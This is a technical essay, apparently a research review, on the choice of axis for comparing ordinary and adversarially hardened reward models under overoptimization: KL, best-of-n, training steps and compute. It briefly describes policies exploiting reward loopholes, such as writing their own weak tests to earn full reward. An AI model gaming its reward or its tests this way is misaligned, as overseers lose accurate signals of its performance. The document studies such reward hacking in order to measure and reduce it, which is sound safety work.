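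*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) explains the difference by writing each score as a nondecreasing function of an exponential random variable. The reward model affects only this function. The KL between the largest of n exponential variables and a single one is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Applying the same function to both can lower the KL but never raise it, and the KL stays the same if no two values map to the same result. Two values map to the same result when responses repeat or scores tie.

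A language model with a length limit has a finite number of possible responses, so the formula is never quite exact for real models. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two independent draws are identical. To guarantee an error below 0.1 nats at n = 1,000, that probability must be under about one in 20 million. Long free-form answers easily meet this condition. If two draws agreed on each successive token with probability 0.9, the chance that they matched over 200 tokens would be less than one in a billion.

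The standard formula for calculating KL from n can overestimate it when answers are short and factual. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's open model Gemma 9B on a few prompts, including a request for the capital of France. On prompts like this, the formula's value was already well above the true KL at around n = 20.

Comparing reward models at the same n can mislead, because the KL divergence from the initial policy can depend on the reward model. Suppose the initial policy answers a risky prompt with the same stock refusal half the time, and otherwise never repeats itself. If one reward model ranks the refusal first, best-of-1,000 almost always refuses, and the KL is 0.69 nats. If another ranks it last, best-of-1,000 almost never refuses, and the KL is 5.9 nats. A hardened reward model and an ordinary one might well differ in how they rank refusals.

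Tied scores have a similar effect. If a reward model scores responses from 1 to 10 and 5% of them get a 10, the KL cannot exceed $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats, however large n becomes.

Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimate for such cases, based on the initial policy's probability $\varepsilon$ of giving the winning response. It nearly equals the standard formula when $n\varepsilon$ is small and is close to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when $n\varepsilon$ is large. They conjecture that its average is never below the true KL, which held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests but is unproven. To avoid the issue, a team can leave out prompts with short fixed answers or label the axis with n, which it knows exactly.

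### One pool of responses for every n

*WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering system that browses the web, introduced an efficient way to measure gold reward at different values of n. The experimenter draws one pool of N responses per prompt and, for each n up to N, averages the winner's gold reward over every possible subset of size n. The more direct method is to run best-of-n many times at a given n, such as 100, and average the winners' gold scores, but doing this separately for every n wastes most of the responses.

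Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy reward, lowest first, and let $g_i$ be the gold reward of the response in position $i$. That response wins a subset only if the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ positions below it, so the average is

$$\hat{R}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_i$$

For example, a pool of four responses might have gold rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, ordered from lowest to highest proxy reward. For n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The estimates for n = 1 to 4 are 0.43, 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20, so the estimated gold reward can rise slightly and then fall even with only four responses.

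The estimate is correct on average at every n, but it gets noisier as n grows. The response with the highest proxy reward has a weight of $n/N$, so at n = N only one response per prompt counts. Drawing more samples may also leave the selected response unchanged. In the riddle from Gao and colleagues' experiment, the answer about a tornado is selected at n = 100, 300 and 1,000. The points on the curve are also computed from shared responses, so the curve looks smoother than it would with independent measurements.

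A stored pool of responses reduces the compute needed to compare reward models. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this method standard practice and says the gold model has to score the pool only once. Each additional reward model then only has to score the same responses. Because the candidates are identical, a difference between two curves can't come from one reward model having been given better samples.

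### What matching on n achieves

Apart from ties and repeats, the formula for KL doesn't depend on the reward model. Comparing two reward models at the same n therefore also compares them at the same KL, with no estimation error on the horizontal axis.

Best-of-n selection depends only on how the scores rank the responses, so doubling every score, adding 5 or compressing the top of the range doesn't change which responses win. A change in the spread of the scores can make a policy change more slowly under reinforcement learning, but it has no effect here unless hardening also reorders the responses.

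If a hardened reward model has a higher peak on this axis, it has picked better responses from the same candidates. A later peak is much weaker evidence of better selection. For example, a "hardened" model could send an arbitrary half of all responses to the bottom of its ranking and otherwise copy the ordinary model. Its best-of-n would then behave roughly like the ordinary model's best-of-n/2. Discarding good and bad candidates alike would delay the peak to twice the n, about 0.7 nats further out, without raising it.

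The experimenter can also use the stored pool to find the highest average gold reward that any proxy could achieve at each n. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a given n, selecting by a reward model gives the highest possible average of that same reward, so selecting by gold reward itself gives this upper limit. With normally distributed gold rewards, the limit at n = 1,000 is 3.24 standard deviations above the initial policy's average. If a proxy already comes close to the limit at some n, hardening it can raise the gold reward only slightly at that n.

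### More comparisons, higher peaks

Aouad and colleagues ran a large test of whether a better reward model raises the peak at matched n. They improved the reward model by adding data and used none of the hardening techniques.

Their training prompts were 1,000 first messages from a public chat dataset. For each prompt, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses, which they split into 300 pairs. The gold model picked the winner of each pair, and they trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For evaluation, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied the subset estimator, and recorded the highest gold reward over a grid of n up to 8,192.

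The peak rose with the number of comparisons M at all three proxy sizes. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 98.9% of the variation for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the largest. Every proxy ranked the same responses, so the higher peaks must come from better selection.

Under the fitted line, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add less than a tenth as much as the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 did. Aouad and colleagues also drew labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the size of the gold-reward difference, which changed about a third of the labels. With these noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest proxy.

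What made the proxies better is less clear. The larger datasets contained more prompts, with the number of comparisons per prompt fixed at 300. They also meant more training, since each proxy made one pass through its data in batches of 600, which gave from 1 update on the smallest dataset to 500 on the largest. An earlier check by Gao and colleagues suggests that the number of updates matters little. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 did much better. But reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so that check covers only the bottom of the range.

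The theory behind the experiment also predicts that the best KL budget grows like $\log M$, so a team using more data should also raise n. A comparison at one fixed n could understate the better proxy's advantage, because that n might be past the weaker proxy's peak but well short of the stronger one's. Taking each proxy's maximum over a grid of n values avoids this if the grid extends beyond both peaks. If the best proxies were still improving at n = 8,192, their reported peaks are too low.

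### Selection rules that use the size of the scores

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with exponential tilting, which reweights the initial policy's responses according to

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The tilted policy maximizes proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL from the initial policy, so it is what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce if it worked perfectly. Its KL depends on the scale of the proxy rewards. If they are normally distributed under the initial policy with standard deviation $s$, the KL is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. With $\beta = 1$, a standard deviation of 2 gives 2 nats and a standard deviation of 4 gives 8.

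Suppose hardening halves every score and does nothing else. Best-of-n still selects the same responses at every n. The tilted policy at $\beta = 1$, however, has a quarter of its former KL if the scores are normally distributed, and on a plot against $1/\beta$, gold reward peaks twice as far out. Halving $\beta$ restores the old policy exactly, so hardening has changed only how far the policy moves at a given $\beta$. Comparing two tilted policies at the same $\beta$ is therefore unfair, and the experimenter has to compute the KL of each.

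Such rescaling does not change the peak over a full sweep of $\beta$. In the experiment, peaks under tilting followed the $\sqrt{\log M}$ line about as closely as peaks under best-of-n, and the line explained at most one percentage point less of the variation in any setting. More comparisons therefore also help under tilting, even though its pace depends on the scores.

Soft best-of-n, the version that Verdun and colleagues study, lies between the two. It draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{R/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds its KL by

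$$\log \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-R_{\max}/T}}$$

for scores between 0 and $R_{\max}$. At n = 1,000, the bound is 2.0 nats if the range of scores is twice the temperature and 3.9 nats if it is four times. Matching on n no longer guarantees a match on KL.

The same paper compares a strong and a weak reward model, using a 1-billion-parameter generator and a language model as judge. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening the selection reduced the damage. But softening also lowers the KL, so this result alone doesn't show that softening reaches a better peak than ordinary best-of-n with a smaller n.

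### Where the sample count runs out

Best-of-n needs about $e^{K+1}$ samples per prompt to reach a KL of $K$ nats, so each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. Ten nats takes about 60,000 samples, 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion, and 30 nats about 29 trillion. Even the 8.0 nats in Aouad and colleagues' evaluation required more than a million responses for 128 prompts.

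A reward model's curve can easily peak beyond the largest n that a team can run. Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n run ended at a distance of 3.16. If their fitted curve peaks at 3.5, reaching the peak takes about 570,000 samples per prompt, over nine times as many as they used. If hardening works by moving the decline to larger distances, it makes this problem more likely. When both curves are still rising at the largest n, the plot shows how quickly the two reward models improve the policy, but not how high their curves peak.

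Best-of-n can also only select from responses that the initial policy samples. A response with a one-in-a-million chance per draw has less than a 1% chance of appearing among 8,192 samples. The theoretical guarantees in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* accordingly weaken as the initial policy becomes less likely to produce the best responses.

Best-of-n sampling also limits which exploits can be found. A reward model may greatly overrate long texts with gibberish in the middle, but if the initial policy almost never writes them, the best-of-n curve won't show this fault. Adversarial training that repairs the fault will then seem to have no effect. Reinforcement learning might still find such texts, because each update samples from a policy already changed by earlier updates. A good best-of-n curve is therefore evidence of robustness only on responses that the initial policy produces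 reasonably often.

### Best-of-n beside reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues optimized against their proxies with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL. Under reinforcement learning, gold reward rose more slowly per nat and started to fall at a higher KL. They attribute this to best-of-n searching close to the initial policy, while reinforcement learning builds each change on the last one.

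Best-of-n uses KL nearly as efficiently as possible. For normally distributed proxy rewards, best-of-1,000 uses 5.9 nats and achieves a gain of 3.24 standard deviations, close to the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ ceiling of 3.44. Beirami and colleagues found the same near-optimality in small artificial examples, measured by how often the selected response beat one from the initial policy. Much of the KL that reinforcement learning uses must therefore go to changes that do little for the proxy reward. If a reward model peaks at 8 nats under best-of-n and at 30 under reinforcement learning, the difference does not show that the reward model is harder to exploit under reinforcement learning.

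Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which reinforcement learning and best-of-n both directly optimize. The two methods' curves looked much more alike on this axis. Reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but later peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

The higher peak matters for tests of hardening because it shows that a proxy can produce a higher gold reward than the best-of-n peak. The size of the gap may be specific to their set-up, which used mostly default PPO settings. They don't explain the gap, but one possible reason is that reinforcement learning can make good responses common even when the initial policy rarely gives them. A hardened reward model that matches an ordinary one under best-of-n could still do better or worse under reinforcement learning.

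### Proxy reward as a common axis

Plotting against proxy reward works for comparing two optimization methods because both use the same reward model. In a comparison of two reward models, each curve's proxy reward comes from a different model. If hardening halves every score, a policy with a proxy reward of 3 and a gold reward of 1 now has a proxy reward of 1.5 and the same gold reward. The hardened model then seems to produce the same quality with half the optimization, although the policy is identical.

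Gao and colleagues dealt with part of this by centering each proxy's scores and then rescaling them so that the implied preference probabilities fit the gold model's on a validation set. This makes scores comparable for ordinary responses. But hardening is meant to change the scores of unusual responses, which matter most late in optimization. For example, Xu and colleagues' pessimistic method lowers the scores of the responses that best-of-n would select.

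Suppose that after such rescaling the winners at n = 1,000 average 3.24 under an ordinary reward model with normally distributed scores, but only 2.0 under a hardened one. Matching the two at a proxy reward of 2.0 would compare best-of-1,000 for the hardened model, with a KL of 5.9 nats, to best-of-n with fewer than 30 samples for the ordinary model, with a KL of about 2.4 nats. If gold reward is still rising at that point, the hardened model will look better simply because its winners were chosen from far more samples.

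Replacing each score with its percentile among the initial policy's responses would remove the problem of scale. Under best-of-n, though, the average percentile is essentially determined by n. Beirami and colleagues show that the proxy scores the best-of-n response above a fresh draw from the initial policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, and exactly that often when there are no ties or repeats. At n = 1,000, this is 99.9% for any reward model. Under reinforcement learning, the percentile would soon level off near 100% while the policy, and possibly its gold reward, kept changing.

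## Reinforcement learning steps and compute as the axis

Most reinforcement learning logs plot reward against the number of training steps, which is exact and easy to record. But the amount of optimization per step differs between set-ups, and even within one set-up it can differ between two reward models.

### What one step contains

A step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes one or more gradient updates to the policy's weights. A step count is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader also knows the number of prompts per batch, responses per prompt and updates per batch.

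In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models on math problems, using 16 responses to each of 48 prompts, or 768 responses, per update. In one variant, the policy first answered 384 prompts, and the trainer then made eight updates from those answers. A run with 100 of these larger batches could be reported as 100 steps or 800, depending on whether a team counts batches or updates.

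By contrast, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used 256 responses per step by default and varied the number from 128 to 1,024. After 100 steps, its default run had used 25,600 responses, a third of the 76,800 that a run with Khatri and colleagues' batch size would have used. Bukharin and colleagues report a batch size of 64 with 4 samples per prompt, which could mean 64 or 256 responses per step.

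Larger batches also make it easier for the policy to discover an exploit. If one response in a thousand contains the exploit, a batch of 256 contains it at least once 23% of the time, and a batch of 1,024 does so 64% of the time. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy has sampled. Consistent with this, Deng and colleagues found that sampling more responses per prompt can make exploitation start after fewer steps.

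### How KL grows during a run

In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly quadratically with the number of steps, so distance d grew roughly in proportion to steps. This is what would happen if every update shifted the policy equally in the same direction. If the updates were in unrelated directions, KL would grow only linearly.

For a single run without a penalty, a plot against steps should therefore look much like a plot against d. A run that reaches 10 nats after 1,000 steps would reach about 40 after 2,000 and 90 after 3,000. Nats per step increase throughout such a run, so d per step measures its pace better.

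With stronger penalties, both KL and gold reward leveled off. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a finite KL, and once a run gets close to that policy, further steps change little. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward depended only on the KL a policy had reached, whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

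On a plot against steps, a run with a strong KL penalty can look immune to overoptimization because its gold reward may stay flat throughout training. A plot against KL shows the later checkpoints clustered around one KL value, so the policy never reached the higher values where gold reward might fall.

How fast KL grows also depends on the policy. Gao and colleagues' larger policy gained less KL per step than their smaller one, so two runs with the same training recipe can reach different KL values at the same step.

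### What changes the pace

The learning rate most directly controls how far the policy moves per step. When updates are very small, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps the policy takes to cover the same path. Many teams also lower the rate during a run, as Deng and colleagues did. Two runs that start at the same rate but have different planned lengths will then have different rates at step 100.

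PPO also clips its updates. It takes the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and removes the incentive to move further once that ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), whose *ReDiF* method trains faster image generators, note that clipping limits each update but not the total movement over many updates. At 20% per batch, a token's probability could grow sixfold in ten batches. Gao and colleagues observe that PPO's limit on each update makes KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. They could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

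The effect of reward scale depends on the rest of the training setup. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so multiplying every reward by a constant has almost no effect. Many algorithms also divide the advantage (the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the average for its prompt) by a standard deviation, which cancels the constant too. With a KL penalty, reward scale can matter again, depending on where the penalty enters the calculation.

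| Set-up | Effect of halving every score |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent, no KL penalty | The first update is half as large |
| Adam, no KL penalty | Almost none |
| Adam, KL penalty subtracted from the reward | Almost the same as doubling β |
| Normalized advantages, KL penalty as a separate loss term | Almost none |

The third row follows because $R/2 - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{init}})$ is half of $R - 2\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{init}})$, and the factor of a half does not affect Adam's updates. The run then levels off at a smaller KL, as with exponential tilting. Tighkhorshid and colleagues chose the arrangement in the fourth row, partly because it makes the strength of the penalty independent of the reward scale.

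### When a better ranking trains more slowly

Hardening can also make scores flatter without shrinking their overall range. It might bring the scores of ordinary responses closer together while keeping very bad responses far below them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyze this through reward variance, the variance of the scores among a policy's own responses to one prompt. They prove that the time needed for the average reward to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

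$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The result holds for gold reward as well as proxy reward. If hardening cuts the variance to an eighth, this minimum time doubles. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small updates, so it doesn't predict the slowdown in a real run.

Their experiments show the effect more directly. They reduced the differences between a gold reward model's scores without changing its ranking of responses. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy separately against this flattened reward, the original gold reward, and five ordinary proxies. On a common scale, the flattened reward had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the proxies. Although it ranked every pair of responses correctly, gold reward rose much more slowly with it than with the less accurate proxies.

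Under best-of-n, where only the ranking matters, no proxy could do better than the flattened reward. Yet on a plot against training time, the flattened reward trails the proxies. Razin and colleagues also found that accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL, and that gold reward under a proxy leveled off sooner and could fall with enough training. Comparing reward models at the same early training step can therefore favor the worse one.

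Hardening a reward model does not necessarily slow training. Averaging five reward models cancels some of their individual noise, which lowers the variance of the scores. But Razin and colleagues suggest that an ensemble can make a flat reward less likely, because one member may separate responses that another scores almost equally.

Normalizing advantages within each prompt should cancel a uniform flattening of the reward model's scores, but it also magnifies tiny differences. If the model scores eight responses within 0.01 of each other, dividing by their standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized training signals, even if they are mostly noise. Normalizing over the whole batch removes the overall scale but keeps differences in spread between prompts. Khatri and colleagues compared both methods against no normalization and found similar performance. However, their rewards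 came from checking answers to math problems, so the result is weak evidence about a learned reward model whose scores have flattened.

### Steps before decline as a measure of robustness

Steps do have a practical advantage, because a developer can schedule 200 updates but can't directly schedule 20 nats of KL. Developers also often have no reliable measure of quality during training. Tighkhorshid and colleagues based the length of their runs on held-out image quality, because the reward kept rising after quality had stopped improving. Without such a check, a developer has to rely on experience from earlier runs to decide when to stop.

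That experience may not transfer well. Judging by the figures Bukharin and colleagues give for their over-optimized baseline, ordinary training did best after 50 steps with synthetic labels and 80 with real data. A developer who used 80 steps with synthetic labels would train for 60% too long. This mistake does less harm when the reward model tolerates more steps.

Bukharin and colleagues claim that the time until hacking is the only known reliable measure of robustness, for two reasons. Attacks on text models are hard to define, and a reward model's accuracy concerns pairs of responses, so an attacker has to construct a misleading pair rather than a single misleading input. Watching a real training run avoids both problems. They acknowledge that the decline in quality is difficult to detect, because human evaluation is expensive and can miss small deteriorations.

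Experiments by Deng and colleagues cast doubt on this measure. They trained policies to solve programming problems, with a loophole that let a policy earn full reward by writing its own weak tests. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the sampled responses exploited a loophole. Onset moved when they changed the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt or the order of the prompts, even with the initial policy and the reward fixed. Four prompt orderings they designed using a simulator delayed onset by 97% on average, compared with four more standard orderings.

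A team could thus nearly double the time until hacking without changing the reward. That is a little less than the effect Bukharin and colleagues report for hardening, where training kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps. Deng and colleagues used programmed rewards, so the size of the effect may differ for learned reward models, but there is no obvious reason why the timing of hacking would stop depending on the learning rate.

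Onset also varies by chance between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times and split each recipe's runs at random into two groups of five. Using one group's median onset to predict the other's gave an average error of 24%, and 45% for one recipe. A modest difference in onset between two reward models, each tested on a few runs, could easily be noise.

The policy can matter even more than the recipe. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most models learned to exploit the same flawed reward within 100 steps, but Llama3.1-8B's exploitation rate stayed near zero throughout, even after fine-tuning that had primed it to cheat. If time until hacking were measured only with Llama, the reward would look robust.

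Time until decline therefore depends on the reward model, the policy and the training recipe. It is still useful for practical questions about one fixed recipe. To attribute a longer time to a better reward model, a team has to check whether the policy moved more slowly. Suppose an ordinary run peaks at step 50 and falls back to its starting quality at step 150. If hardening moves these points to steps 150 and 450, a threefold slowdown could explain both changes. A uniform slowdown can't explain the result if the peak stays at step 50 and only the return to starting quality moves to step 450.

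Measures other than time are also available. *HARVE* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of good and hacked responses, and reports how often the good response gets the higher score. Eight open models averaged between 68% and 84%, but one of them scored only 21% on an attack that removes hedging from the text. This test involves no policy training, so the learning rate cannot affect it. However, reinforcement learning may find an exploit that the test set lacks. Bukharin and colleagues offer another test by training an adversarial policy to search for new exploits, but the search's success depends on the training settings.

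### What to count as compute

Counting compute puts steps of different sizes on a common scale, but only if every team counts the same things. The main costs of a training step are:

- sampling responses from the policy
- updating the policy's weights
- running the initial policy on those responses, if there is a KL penalty
- scoring the responses with the reward model, once for each member of an ensemble

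Scoring with an ensemble of five reward models instead of one can increase the arithmetic per response token by roughly two thirds. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the policy and each reward model have $N$ parameters, a response token requires $2N$ operations for sampling, $6N$ for the update, $2N$ for running the initial policy and $2N$ for scoring, or $12N$ in total. With five reward models, the total is $20N$. GPU-hours would probably increase by less, because a GPU scores a finished response more efficiently than it generates one token by token.

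GPU-hours are easier to measure than operations but depend on the hardware and the software. Deng and colleagues estimated GPU-hours by multiplying the length of each run by four, the number of A100 chips it used, so their totals include time spent saving checkpoints. Khatri and colleagues used newer GB200 chips, so GPU-hours in the two studies are not directly comparable. They also found that reducing the time chips spent idle made training much more efficient but left its eventual performance about the same.

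Within one set-up, steps and GPU-hours can lead to similar conclusions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted the same runs on both axes and reached similar qualitative conclusions, even though each step took longer as responses grew. The choice of axis is riskier when comparing reward models. If hardening a reward model halves the length of responses, each step with the hardened model takes roughly half as much compute, so that model will look better on the compute axis even when both policies improve equally per step.

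### The price of adversarial training

Bukharin and colleagues report totals of 224 A100-hours for conventional training and 672 for adversarial training with two rounds. Training a reward model takes 4 hours on 8 chips, or 32 A100-hours. Training either a standard or an adversarial policy takes 12 hours on 16 chips, or 192 A100-hours. Bukharin and colleagues do not itemize the 672 hours, but the total matches the following count.

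| | Conventional | Adversarial, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models (32 hours each) | 1 | 3 |
| Adversarial policies (192 hours each) | 0 | 2 |
| Final policy (192 hours) | 1 | 1 |
| Total A100-hours | 224 | 672 |

Hardening itself thus adds 448 hours, mostly for training the two adversarial policies. This total leaves out the second reward model that the attack needs, whose scores must differ from the target's. It also leaves out the third adversarial policy that would be needed to confirm that the attack fails after the second round, which would take another 192 hours. Tuning is not included either, although Bukharin and colleagues tried several learning rates for the reward model and three settings for the attack.

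The 672-hour total is also based on a final policy run of ordinary length. If a team used the hardened model's greater tolerance to train for three times as many steps, the final run would take 384 hours longer, bringing the total to 1,056. But a team can reuse a hardened reward model, and over ten policies the extra 448 hours come to about 45 per policy.

A fair comparison on compute would set adversarial training against other uses of the same 448 hours. That is enough time to train 14 more ordinary reward models for an ensemble, or to complete two more conventional runs and keep the best policy of the three. If adversarial training beats a single conventional run but not the best of three, it is a poor use of that compute, even if the reward model it produces is harder to exploit.

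### Paying once or paying for every query

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute once, during training, and the policy then answers each query with a single response. Best-of-n requires no policy training but draws n responses for every query. Deng and colleagues generated over 19.3 million responses in about 9,000 A100-hours, which gives a rough estimate of 2,100 responses per A100-hour.

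At that rate, the 99 extra responses for best-of-100 take about 0.046 A100-hours per query, so the 192 hours that Bukharin and colleagues use to train a policy would cover about 4,200 queries. The estimate is crude, because the rate includes the time for training updates and comes from models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, while Bukharin and colleagues trained one of 8 billion. Even if sampling were ten times as fast, the break-even point would be only about 42,000 queries, which a popular service would soon pass. But a team that needs good answers to 500 prompts just once would need about 23 hours for best-of-100 at the original rate, far less than training a policy would take.

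The calculation compares compute and assumes that both methods give good enough answers. It leaves out the compute for the reward model, which both methods need. Hardening the reward model adds 448 hours to either method, so it doesn't change the break-even point unless it changes how many samples or training steps the team needs.

### Separating the ceiling from efficiency

Khatri and colleagues offer a way to separate how well a training method can eventually do from how quickly it gets there. They fit performance $R_C$ after compute $C$ with

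$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the initial performance and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which half of the possible gain has arrived, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Doubling $C_{\text{mid}}$ alone means that every level of performance takes twice as much compute, with the same ceiling, which is a change of pace on the compute axis.

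In experiments totaling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, advantage normalization and the order of training prompts mostly affected efficiency. Other choices changed the performance ceiling. For example, using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better with little compute were worse with more, so comparing methods at a single amount of compute could have led to the wrong choice.

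The formula can't describe overoptimization, because its curve never turns down. It suits rewards based on whether an answer is correct, where more training usually helps or at least does little harm.

Compute is the right axis for deciding whether hardening is worth the extra computation, how to divide a budget between comparisons and reward models, or whether to use reinforcement learning or best-of-n. It is a poor axis for judging which reward model is better. In Bukharin and colleagues' work, if the axis counts everything, conventional training ends at hour 224, while policy training against the hardened model doesn't start until hour 480. Counting only policy training removes that delay, but each policy's peak gold reward is the same either way.

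## Comparing two reward models at matched KL and at matched steps

Suppose a team trains one policy against an ordinary reward model and another against a hardened one, and measures the gold reward of both throughout training. Comparing the two gold rewards at a single step count or KL value is quickest, but it can give the wrong answer. Comparing the peaks of two complete sweeps avoids this problem, because the height of a peak is the same on every axis.

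### Why a change of axis leaves the peak height alone

Let $G(t)$ be a run's gold reward after $t$ steps, and let $h(t)$ be the same checkpoint's position on another axis, such as KL. Suppose $h$ is strictly increasing, so that a later checkpoint always lies further to the right. The curve on the new axis is $G(h^{-1}(x))$. It passes through the same gold rewards in the same order, so

$$\max_x\, G(h^{-1}(x)) = \max_t\, G(t)$$

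The peak moves sideways, from $t^*$ to $h(t^*)$, and keeps its height.

Two reward models usually need different functions $h$, because one policy may gain KL faster than the other. The argument applies to each curve separately, so changing the axis alone doesn't change the difference between their peak heights. If the hardened model's peak is 0.3 higher on a plot against steps, it is also 0.3 higher on a plot against KL, distance d or GPU-hours.

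Statisticians who study whole curves call vertical differences between them "amplitude variation" and horizontal differences "phase variation" (Gertheiss, Rügamer and colleagues, 2023, *Functional Data Analysis*). Children's growth curves show both, since children differ in height and in when their growth spurts come. *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (Marron, Ramsay and colleagues, 2015) describes phase variation with a function like $h$, which converts between clock time and a "system time" in which all girls reach puberty at the same age.

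If two training runs differ only in pace, their gold-reward curves pass through the same values in the same order, but at different steps. Plotting gold reward against KL instead of steps is an attempt to remove this difference in timing. It works only if gold reward has the same relation to KL under both reward models.

The argument also depends on the team looking at complete curves. The choice of axis can still change the conclusion if the team compares the policies at a single matched point, stops before the peak, extrapolates from a fitted formula, or averages runs that peak in different places.

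### One ordinary model and three hardened ones

We can quantify this with the fitted formula for reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. Suppose the ordinary reward model has the made-up coefficients used earlier, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. Its gold reward then peaks at 1.79, at a KL of 20 nats.

Suppose hardening only slows the run. Gold reward depends on d exactly as before, but d grows by 0.005 per step instead of 0.01. At step 300, the ordinary model's policy is at d = 3 and the hardened model's is at d = 1.5, so the hardened model looks worse by 0.42 in gold reward. At step 1,000, the policies are at d = 10 and d = 5, and the hardened model looks better by 0.99. The ranking reverses at about step 609. Both curves peak at 1.79 and coincide when plotted against KL, so comparing at matched KL correctly shows no difference here.

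Now suppose hardening improves the reward model and lowers $\beta$ to 0.35. The peak rises by 0.45, to 2.24, and moves out to 41 nats. At a matched distance the hardened model leads by $0.05\,d\log d$, or 0.16 at 9 nats and 1.15 at 100. A matched-KL comparison therefore correctly ranks the hardened model higher at any KL above 1 nat. But the lead matches the true gain in peak height only near 29 nats, a location nobody would know in advance.

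A hardened reward model can also stretch the curve along the KL axis. Suppose the policy has to move twice as far in d for the same gold reward, perhaps because it drifts more in ways that don't affect quality. The peak is still 1.79, but it occurs at 80 nats instead of 20. The hardened model looks 0.28 worse at 20 nats and 0.99 better at 100. Comparing at matched KL is then as misleading as comparing at matched steps was for the slower run.

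| Effect of hardening | Compared at | Ordinary | Hardened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower run, same curve | step 300 | 1.68 | 1.26 | −0.42 |
| | step 1,000 | 0.79 | 1.78 | +0.99 |
| | peaks (steps 448 and 896) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Higher peak | 9 nats | 1.68 | 1.85 | +0.16 |
| | 100 nats | 0.79 | 1.94 | +1.15 |
| | peaks (20 and 41 nats) | 1.79 | 2.24 | +0.45 |
| Curve stretched to twice the distance | 20 nats | 1.79 | 1.52 | −0.28 |
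| | 100 nats | 0.79 | 1.78 | +0.99 |
| | peaks (20 and 80 nats) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0 |

(The differences come from unrounded values.)

If the policy with the stretched curve gained 0.01 in d per step, like the ordinary one, its plot against steps would be identical to the slower run's. A plot against KL distinguishes the two, because the slower run's curve lies on top of the ordinary one. Hardening has not improved the best reachable policy in either case, and a team can see this on any axis by comparing the heights of the peaks.

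To demonstrate overoptimization, a team has to keep training until the policy trained against the ordinary reward model gets worse. By then, a hardened reward model that only slows the run or stretches the curve will often look better. Late matched comparisons are therefore biased toward concluding that hardening works, and early ones are biased against it.

### Stopping before the peak

In the example with the higher peak, a team that stopped both sweeps at 9 nats would see a gain of 0.16, little more than a third of the real one. Because both curves would still be rising, the team would also find it hard to tell whether the hardened model would reach a higher peak or just reach the same peak sooner.

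Marron and colleagues illustrate a general identifiability problem with parallel straight lines. One can describe the differences between the lines as vertical or horizontal shifts, and both descriptions fit the data equally well. The rising parts of two overoptimization curves pose much the same problem.

Completing only the ordinary model's sweep can be enough to show that the hardened model has a higher peak. Once the team knows that the ordinary curve peaks at 1.79, a gold reward from the hardened model that exceeds 1.79 by more than the measurement noise shows that its peak is higher, because a change of pace alone can't raise the peak. In the example, the hardened model passes 1.79 at about 7.9 nats, long before its own peak. The excess gives only a minimum for the gain. The team needs to complete both sweeps to measure the full gain or to conclude that there is none.

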